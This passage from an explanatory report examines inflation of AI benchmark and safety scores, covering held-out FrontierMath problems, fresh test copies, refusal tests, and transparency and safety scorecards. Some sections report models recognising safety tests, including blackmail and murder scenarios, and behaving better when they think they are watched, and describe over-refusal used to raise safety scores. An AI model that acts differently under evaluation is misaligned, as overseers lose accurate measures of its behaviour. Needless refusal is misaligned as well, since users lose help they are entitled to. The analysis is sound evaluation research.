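The researchers made the last recommendation because 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings when visitors' questions change. In one simulation, model D usually lost to model B on one kind of task but beat it 80% of the time on another. When the researchers retired D before the second kind became common, its rating never caught up, and the order of the other models changed too. A public list helps readers notice such cases but doesn't correct the ratings. Arena does reweight its regression so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores.

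In its 2025 reply, LMArena also planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rule applies to every model that Arena first tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" new votes. New votes reduce the error caused by luck in private testing. If the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the expected error to about 6 points. New votes don't remove points that a version gained by suiting voters' tastes.

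Willison asked for a note beside each top model listing how many versions its developer had tested and how the others had scored. The current rules don't require one. From the number of versions alone, a reader could estimate how much of the top model's score was due to luck. The other scores would show whether it came from a strong family of models or was an exception.

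## How large the inflation of AI benchmark scores is

Researchers estimate how much a benchmark score is inflated by comparing a model's score on a test its developer could prepare for with its score on a similar test the developer couldn't prepare for. They can't measure inflation directly because they would need to know the model's true ability.

Researchers have estimated this inflation in three ways. Some write a new version of a public test, following the original procedure, and measure how far scores drop. Others withhold part of a test from developers and compare scores on that part with scores on the rest. A third group compares benchmarks on which developers publish results with benchmarks they ignore.

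Comparing a model's scores on a public test and a new version with different questions can give a misleading estimate of inflation. Suppose a model scores 80% on the public test but would score only 70% without special preparation. Six of the extra points come from memorised answers and four from practice with the same kind of question. On the new version, the model loses the six points but keeps the four, because the practice helps there too. If the new questions are also slightly harder and lower every model's score by three points, the model scores 71%, a drop of nine points. Researchers who attributed the whole drop to memorisation would overestimate its effect and miss the effect of practice.

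A held-out part drawn at random from the same test is equally hard on average, but it is often small, so chance affects its scores more. It also has to stay secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testers have to send a commercial model the full text of every question, and the developer can keep a copy. Comparing whole benchmarks can detect practice as well as memorisation, but only if developers neglected the benchmarks for which they publish no scores.

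### Fresh copies of ImageNet and GSM8K

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs by the procedure originally used for ImageNet, an image-classification test. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and those that had improved most on the old photographs had also improved most on the new ones. Years of competition on one test had therefore produced real progress.

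Most of the drop in accuracy probably occurred because the new photographs were harder. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues traced this to a statistical bias in how the photographs had been selected. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 percentage points remained unexplained.

In 2024, a team at Scale AI checked language models for inflated scores on the school mathematics test GSM8K by writing about 1,200 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on the original, while the leading models of the time lost little. With 1,200 questions in each set and scores near 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points, so GSM1k could detect heavy memorisation but not a point or two of inflation.

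GSM1k also can't measure the benefit of practising school mathematics in general, because much of a model's score could come from such practice and the model could still do equally well on GSM1k and GSM8K. This benefit may be larger than the one GSM1k does measure. In the earlier comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models lost nearly all of their lead on GSM8K once every model had practised.

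### FrontierMath and its hidden problems

School mathematics is now too easy to separate the leading models. More recent evidence comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with mathematicians. It has four tiers, and each Tier 4 problem can take a specialist several days.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it can't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until OpenAI was about to present its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known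 about the arrangement.

In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had a large share of the benchmark's problems and solutions, but said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy testing. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it kept the agreement, but Epoch AI can compare how OpenAI's model performs on the problems the company had access to and on the rest.

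Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 problems in the private test set for Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. The table combines these results with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. For GPT-5 Pro, it counts a problem as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of two runs.

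| OpenAI model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as would be expected if it had memorised them. But OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 25 points. The result is compatible both with no inflation and with inflation that makes up almost half of the 52% score. OpenAI also had the text of the 53 problems, so it could have asked its own mathematicians to solve them or trained the model on similar ones.

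Tier 4 is a better test because OpenAI had neither the held-out problems nor their solutions. All three models solved a larger share of the held-out problems than of the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI reports that the gap for GPT-5.4 Pro is close to statistically significant but not quite there. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The three models' results are not independent, because all three worked on the same 48 problems.

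The 20 hidden problems may be easier, which could conceal some inflation. Epoch AI could check by testing models from companies that never had access to the 28 problems OpenAI could study. Suppose a rival's model solved 15% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 hidden ones. It would match GPT-5.4 Pro on the hidden problems but trail it by 10 points on the other 28, which would suggest inflation.

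Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The scores above come from the older version, and if one group had more faulty problems than the other, the comparison is distorted. The errors could also help detect memorisation. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the old answer key has probably seen the key, unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author.

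Hiding a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will solve it in the intended way. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. This broke no rule, because Epoch AI allows models to search the literature. Finding the right paper is a useful skill, but not the one the problem was meant to test.

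The held-out scores are reasonable evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI's models succeed on FrontierMath mainly because they have memorised the solutions. They are weaker evidence against milder advantages, because a company with hundreds of the problems can use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its harness, and both would probably raise its score on the hidden problems too. The results also don't cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

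### Benchmarks that developers report

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers looked for inflation across many developers at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated these quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year.

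To detect gaming, one study estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks it classed as "optimized-for" and once from the others. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published its own model's result on it. If developers inflate their scores on these benchmarks, the first estimate should be higher.

Benchmarks that developers ignore tend to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine in the "optimized-for" group, which they compared with the ten other benchmarks with results for the most models. To give the two estimates a shared reference point, they placed one benchmark in both groups and repeated the calculation with each benchmark in that role.

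On average, models came out 0.12 units more capable on the "optimized-for" benchmarks. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, that is about 2.6 months of progress, though they describe it as a sixth of a year, or two months. A 0.12-unit increase would raise a score of 50% to 53% on a benchmark where *α* is 1, and to 59% where *α* is 3.

Such a gap could arise even if developers had gamed nothing, because any two groups of benchmarks differ somewhat. Ho and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, in which they divided the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap, repeating this 100 times for each reference benchmark. The random gap was at least as large as the real one 22% of the time on average, and between 10% and 37% of the time depending on the reference benchmark. The study therefore found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise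 for benchmarks or report their scores selectively.

A test with so few benchmarks could easily miss real inflation. Ho and colleagues don't report how large an effect they could have detected, but their results allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the measured gap would have to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the test to detect inflation four times out of five, the true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The finding is evidence against inflation much larger than that, but not against inflation equal to a few months of progress.

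The definition of "optimized-for" weakens the test further. A single published score puts a benchmark in this group, so the private FrontierMath problems count, although no developer except OpenAI had access to most of them. Developers can also train for a benchmark without publishing a result. GSO, which tests how well models speed up software, is classed as not "optimized-for", but training for other programming tests may raise scores on it too. Such misclassifications make the two groups more alike and shrink the gap between them. If developers had inflated their results on three of the nine benchmarks by the equivalent of 0.4 units, and not on the other six, the average gap would be only about 0.13.

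The researchers' choice of data also leaves out some likely cases of gaming. They avoided models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, because these would distort the estimates of general capability. This makes sense for the study's main purpose, tracking progress, but it means the gap describes ordinary results for well-known models and not the most aggressive attempts to top a leaderboard. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, also funded the work.

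A sharper test would compare each developer's scores on the benchmarks it reports itself with the scores that the same formula predicts. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. Researchers would still need fresh or hidden tasks to tell whether a company is gaming a programming benchmark or really does build better programming models.

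### Do private tests wear out as fast as public ones?

Another study might seem to suggest that hiding a test's questions does no good. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks to find out which kinds become saturated. They measured saturation by how closely the top five models' scores bunch together:

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

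Here *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the statistical uncertainty in comparing two models. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty was about 3.4 points, so *R* was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers classed as high.

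Public and private benchmarks had similar indices. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful in the long term.

The index doesn't measure inflation, so this doesn't show that developers inflate their scores on private tests as much as on public ones. If five developers honestly build models that solve 99% of the problems, the index is close to 1. If one of five equal developers memorises the answers and pulls ahead by 15 points, the index falls, so gaming makes the test look less saturated. Adding ten points to everyone's score would leave the index almost unchanged.

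LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to prevent contamination, had an index of 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79% on it. The leading models may have been about equally good at its tasks. A test can stop being able to rank the best models for this reason, even if its scores remain accurate.

The comparison also includes very few private benchmarks. One version of the paper counts four private and 56 public, while another counts eight and 52. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, chance alone would produce a result that favourable about 6% of the time. Comparing the indices themselves uses more information, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy.

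Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, since more questions reduce the uncertainty and so raise *R*. Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test could explain it. Real progress could also explain it, because improving models eventually become too capable for any fixed test. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the cause.

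### When rankings survive

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study of practice on GSM8K, has done research with colleagues that suggests rankings hold up when all the models have been prepared for a test to a similar extent.

ImageNet largely met this condition because it came with a standard set of training photographs. On the fresh copy, the programs' scores fell by similar amounts and their ranking stayed the same. Language-model developers, however, choose their own training data and may prepare for the same test to very different degrees. As described earlier, different benchmarks more often ranked models in the same order after Hardt and others gave every model the same training.

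A correct ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants the best model. But a hospital that requires 90% accuracy before it uses any model needs the score itself to be right. Even if inflation raised every score equally, the hospital could accept a model whose true accuracy is below 90%.

### The measured gaps

The table lists these estimates and three discussed earlier: the effect of practice on similar questions, Gallego's test of automated search, and Geruso and Layton's estimate of coding intensity in Medicare.

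| Design | What researchers compared | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | ImageNet, old and new photographs | 11 to 14 points lower on the new ones, but mostly because they were harder |
| Fresh copy | GSM8K and GSM1k | Up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, with little change for leading models |
| Held-out solutions | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro | 10 points higher where OpenAI had the solutions, not significant |
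| Held-out problems | FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 points lower where OpenAI had the problems, not significant |
| Reported and unreported benchmarks | Capability estimates from the two groups | 0.12 units higher on reported benchmarks, not significant |
| Equal practice | Newer and older models with the same training computation | Newer models' lead shrank from 7 points to half a point on MMLU, and from 19 to half a point on GSM8K |
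| Held-out settings | Programs that automated search had made faster | 14 of 53 improvements (26%) reflected overfitting |
| County comparison | Medicare risk scores under private and traditional coding | 6% to 16% higher in private plans, depending on the type of plan |

The units differ because the scores mean different things. A risk score that is 6% too high raises a plan's payment by about 6%, but a point on an AI test has no fixed value. Going from 50% to 57% is a relative increase of 14%. Going from 90% to 97% is a relative increase of only 8%, but it eliminates 70% of the model's errors. The capability units come from a fitted curve and correspond to different numbers of points on different benchmarks. The figure for automated search counts the improvements that failed to carry over, not their size.

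The Medicare figure also covers a whole market, since it estimates how much private plans raise their members' scores on average. The AI figures come from particular models and tests, which researchers often chose because they suspected a problem or had access to the data. An average of these figures therefore wouldn't describe AI benchmark scores in general.

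## Safety tests and public safety scorecards

Outsiders score AI companies on safety as well as capability. Some test how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses to help plan a crime. Others grade the company on a list of indicators, such as whether it publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers. Developers can raise either kind of score without making their models safer, but there is less evidence of deliberate gaming here than on capability tests.

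### Refusing more to score better

In a simple refusal test, the tester sends a model harmful requests and counts the unsafe replies, often using another model as the judge. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get a perfect score. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a needless refusal contains nothing dangerous, so a judge such as LlamaGuard-3 correctly labels it safe.

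Testers therefore also need harmless requests that look harmful. The best-known set is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites a safe prompt about how to "kill a process", meaning to stop a computer program. In the original study, *XSTest* (2023), researchers read every reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. They counted it as a refusal when a model suggested decorating a piñata instead of smashing it.

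*Refusal Tokens* (2024) gives figures for the trade-off. The researchers trained a model to mark each reply as an answer or a refusal before writing it, and could switch off the refusal marker. They also trained a version with separate markers for different categories of refusal.

| Version of the model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 17.2% | 89.0% |
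| One refusal marker, on | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| One refusal marker, off | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Category markers, on | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category markers, off | 6.8% | 72.5% |

On a test of only unsafe prompts, switching the single marker on raises the score from 63.5% to 90.5%. The model gives fewer harmful replies, but it also refuses almost three times as many safe prompts, which the score doesn't count. If a harmful reply and a needless refusal are equally bad, switching the marker on is better only when more than about 29% of requests are unsafe. In XSTest, 44% of prompts are unsafe, but most people's requests are harmless. However, one harmful reply may do more damage than hundreds of needless refusals, so the right balance depends on the use.

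The category markers brought a clearer improvement. Compared with the model without markers, this version refused 5.2 percentage points fewer safe prompts and only half a point fewer unsafe ones, so it had become better at telling the two apart. A tester who sees both refusal rates can distinguish this from a model that has only become more cautious, and some researchers now routinely check for added caution. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses XSTest to rule out extra refusals as the reason a new training method lowered a model's harm score.

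XSTest is a fixed public list, so a developer could train a model to answer its 250 safe prompts and leave it overcautious elsewhere. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that such tests judge each prompt separately and can't show whether a slight rewording would turn an answer into a refusal. It tests groups of paraphrases instead. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a set of 580 prompts and a set of longer conversations in which the model has to use the context to see that a request is harmless.

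These studies show that a developer could raise a safety score by making its model refuse more requests, but they don't show that any developer has done so for the sake of the score. Companies also have a commercial reason not to, since needless refusals annoy customers. Some companies report the side effects themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more often discouraging or moralising towards users.

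### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model can also do better on a safety test because it has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how often this happens by combining each model's results on capability benchmarks into a single score and calculating how strongly safety scores correlated with it across models. The correlation was strong for around half of the safety benchmarks. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in models' safety scores.

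| Relationship with general capability | What the safety benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Strong | Alignment, truthfulness, overseeing capable models, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak | Bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attacks that adapt |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), risk of helping to build weapons |

The title refers to the practice of presenting capability progress as safety progress. This isn't necessarily gaming by the causal test. If a more capable model makes fewer false statements, it really is more truthful, and its users benefit. But the company can't take the higher score as evidence that its safety research worked, and a regulator can't assume from it that the company has put more effort into safety.

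The result describes models from 2024, and the correlations can change as developers work on particular problems. In 2024, for instance, more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy, but Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. That comparison covers only two models from one company, so checking whether the general pattern still holds would require repeating the 2024 calculation with current models.

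### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark includes practice prompts for developers, but the official test prompts are hidden.

Comparing a model's results on practice prompts and hidden ones can reveal gaming, as with FrontierMath's hidden problems. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of 1,000 practice prompts and 3% of 1,000 hidden ones. If both sets are equally hard, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 700 tests, so the developer has probably fitted the model to the practice prompts. If the two rates were equal, the model's good behaviour would at least extend to new prompts of the same kind.

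Equal rates wouldn't rule out excessive refusals, because a model that refuses everything does equally well on both sets. The hidden prompts also can't stop AI developers from influencing the test's design. The benchmark's many contributors include people from Meta, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. They know the technology well, but their employers develop AI models and so have an interest in how the test defines safety.

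### When a model recognises the test

Hidden prompts also fail if the model detects the test and behaves better because of it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did. The model's internal activity also appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. Anthropic says this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP, describes changes in behaviour between contexts as a new challenge for safety testing.

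Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The tester sees misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs. In real use, where the model has no test to recognise, the rate is 5%, ten times as high. More runs of the same test would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

Anthropic has already discounted some good results for this reason. In October 2025 it chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had often said it recognised the tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so, since they were all variants of three stories.

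Testers can look inside the model for signals that it silently recognises a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched for these signals, suppressed them and studied the effect on the model's behaviour. If a model behaves worse afterwards, its original score was probably too good. The method isn't conclusive, because suppressing the signals might disturb other parts of the model.

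A developer may want an honest result and still get a score that is too high, because the model has learned what tests look like. The three models here all come from Anthropic, so their results don't show how common the problem is at other companies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Test recognition can't distort a scorecard that grades only what a company discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is one such scorecard and the closest AI counterpart to Medicare's risk score. It grades developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its main model. Each yes earns one point, so a company can see the value of a disclosure as easily as an insurer can look up the value of a diagnosis.

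The average has risen and fallen sharply. Six companies have taken part every time: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Average of the six regular companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 43 |

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then published. In these reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The new information raised the average score by 14.2 points, about two thirds of the total increase.

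Much of the new information was about computing power, usage policies and data labour, meaning the people who write or label training data. Companies earned 17% of the available points on data labour in 2023 and 50% in 2024. The 2024 figure drops to 36% without the three developers that said they used no outside workers. The share fell from 20% to 7% on access to training data, where disclosure can expose a company to lawsuits.

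Companies new to the index in 2024 averaged only one point less than returning companies, so earlier experience of being scored made little visible difference. The invitation to submit a report probably mattered more. But all 14 companies had volunteered, and five others that the researchers approached did not take part.

### What happened when the indicators changed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It also made some requirements stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing several things its model could do, even vaguely, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

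Most of the drop in the index's average score between the 2024 and 2025 editions comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies in both editions lost about 6 points on average, while the overall average fell by 17. The four other companies in the 2025 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the lower scores as a loss of transparency, though it notes that the criteria had changed.

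Even the 6-point drop comes mainly from two companies. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, while the other seven gained 1.6 on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer outweighed five losses. In 2024 anyone could download Mistral's main model, but by 2025 its main model was closed and the company had stopped submitting its own report. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those whose information the researchers had to find themselves averaged 25. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, where the averages were 4.6 and 3.5 points. So the companies without reports were somewhat less open, but they also missed points that required inside information.

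Lower scores after a change of rules could mean that companies had disclosed only what the old indicators counted, just as a model that has memorised a test does worse on new questions. They could also mean that the new indicators were harder. The average scores don't show which explanation is right, but some companies clearly became less open. They stopped disclosing facts they had published before, which a change of rules can't explain. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

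### Is it gaming to disclose what an index counts?

The answer depends on what people take the score to mean. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index is meant to encourage companies to share more information, so a company that publishes its costs to earn a point is doing what the index intends. IBM, which scored a record 95 in 2025, estimated that one of its models cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Customers and economists can use that figure whatever IBM's motive was. Almost all of IBM's answers also follow the format of the researchers' sample answers, which makes them easier to compare with other companies'.

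Disclosure can raise a company's score without making any model safer, which can mislead a buyer who takes the score as a sign of safety. Bommasani and colleagues warn against this reading, and they acknowledge that companies can game transparency by publishing information of little use. The 2025 rules left some room for that. A company could earn a point by stating that it didn't have the information and naming the organisation that did, and it could usually earn one by explaining that a contract prevented disclosure.

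Since every indicator is worth one point, the cost model predicts that companies will start with those that are easiest to satisfy. The results fit this. In 2024, 12 of 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated the risk of unintentional harm and four the risk of deliberate misuse. In 2025, 12 of 13 published results on their models' abilities, but only four published risk results at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, information that would have helped outsiders detect contamination. But companies would probably advertise abilities and keep quiet about risks even without an index, so the pattern is weak evidence that they were trying to raise their scores.

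A higher score is also worth more to some companies than to others. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46 on the index in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, perhaps because business customers ask about training data and risks before they buy. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked for the information. This is direct evidence that the index influenced companies through their customers' interest in the facts as well as through the score.

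Public scores can also lead companies to improve their products. Bommasani and colleagues cite two audits of face recognition. In 2017 researchers found that three companies' systems worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later those systems had smaller gaps, but two systems that the first audit hadn't covered had large ones. The three companies may have concentrated on what the audit measured, but their products did become fairer by that measure.

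### The AI Safety Index

The Transparency Index rewards disclosure regardless of what a company discloses. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts also judge the quality of companies' practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity), governance and information sharing. The experts grade each company from A+ to F in the areas they know, and the institute averages the results. The evidence on current harms includes models' results on safety benchmarks, so the weaknesses of those tests can affect a company's grade.

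The indicators are public but have no fixed weights. A company knows that the experts will look at its whistleblowing policy, for example, but not how much the policy will count. This makes the index harder to interpret than a list of 100 equal points, but it lets the experts mark down an impressive document that has little substance. A company also has less chance to challenge its grade, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

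Companies can answer the index's 35-question survey about practices they haven't made public. The table shows the overall results from July 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
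| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but this explains little of the difference in scores. If the experts weighted those ten equally, an A instead of an F for answering would add about 0.07 to the overall score, enough to put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud but not to explain Anthropic's lead over Mistral. Answers may also raise scores by giving the experts more evidence, and companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

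On its website, the Future of Life Institute also tells companies how to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice would change how a company works, such as a suggestion that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its safety advisory group. Other advice is mainly about documents, such as a suggestion that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework. The institute also tells Mistral to "improve weak safety benchmark performance", which Mistral could do partly by training its models to refuse more.

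In the 2026 results, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A scorecard that counted only published frameworks would have rewarded these companies, while the experts could take the weaker pledges into account. There is little sign that any company wrote its framework to get a better grade. Deadlines under new European and American laws were approaching, so the companies had reason to update their frameworks anyway.

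## Which remedies carry over to AI evaluation

Deductions, rewritten formulas and audits work in Medicare to the extent that CMS can measure score inflation, check records and take money back. AI evaluators have less power over the companies they score, as the table shows.

| | Private Medicare plans | AI benchmarks and scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| What a higher score brings | A known payment from the government | Publicity, customers and investment of uncertain value |
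| Who reports the features | Insurers, from doctors' records | Often the developer, sometimes an outside tester |
| Comparison group with little reason to game | Patients in traditional Medicare | None for most benchmarks |
| Records behind the score | Medical records, which insurers must hand over in an audit | Training data and test logs, which developers mostly keep private |
| Penalties | Repayment, and triple damages for knowingly false claims | Mostly bad publicity or removal from a leaderboard |

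AI evaluators have one large advantage over CMS, which never examines patients. A tester with access to a model can give it new tasks at any time, and can give competing models the same tasks.

The most important difference between Medicare and AI evaluation is that training towards a test can produce real ability. Adding a diagnosis code to a patient's record doesn't make the patient sicker, so it doesn't raise the costs that the risk score is meant to predict. AI evaluators therefore need remedies that distinguish real improvement from score inflation. If a model's score rises by 20 points and 14 of them carry over to fresh tasks, a remedy that cancelled all 20 would discourage work that benefits customers.

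### Deductions need a baseline

CMS can judge whether its 5.9% deduction is large enough because traditional Medicare shows how doctors record diagnoses when they earn little by it. No group of leading AI developers is similarly indifferent to its scores. An evaluator could try several substitutes:

- **Hidden questions.** The gap between a model's scores on public and hidden questions estimates that model's own inflation. But if the model answers about 80% of 200 hidden questions correctly, that score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a gap of five points could be chance.
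- **Benchmarks that developers don't report.** These could show the average inflation across the market. When Ho and colleagues tried this, the gap they found was too uncertain to set a deduction by.
- **Open models.** Experiments like those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure how much practice can add to a score, but not how much practice a commercial developer gave its own model.

Even if the tester estimated average inflation well, deducting it from every score would punish careful developers. Suppose a hospital requires 90% accuracy. One developer's model is right 92% of the time and scores 92%. A rival's model is right 86% of the time but scores 96% because its developer trained it on the test. Average inflation is five points, so the tester takes five points off both scores. The first model drops to 87% and fails, while the rival's passes with 91%.

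A uniform deduction in Medicare at least corrects total spending. Subtracting the same number of points from every AI model's score could correct the average, but that doesn't help buyers, who choose individual models, and it leaves a leaderboard's ranking unchanged. On tests of dangerous abilities, developers benefit from low scores, so the tester would have to add points instead. A separate deduction for each model would be fairer, but to calculate it the tester would need the model's score on hidden questions, and could publish that score instead.

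### New questions, new weights and retirement

Replacing test questions does more to stop memorisation than any score deduction. Ganhotra recommends LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as an answer to ageing benchmarks. The test groups its problems by date, so testers can score a model on problems that appeared after its training.

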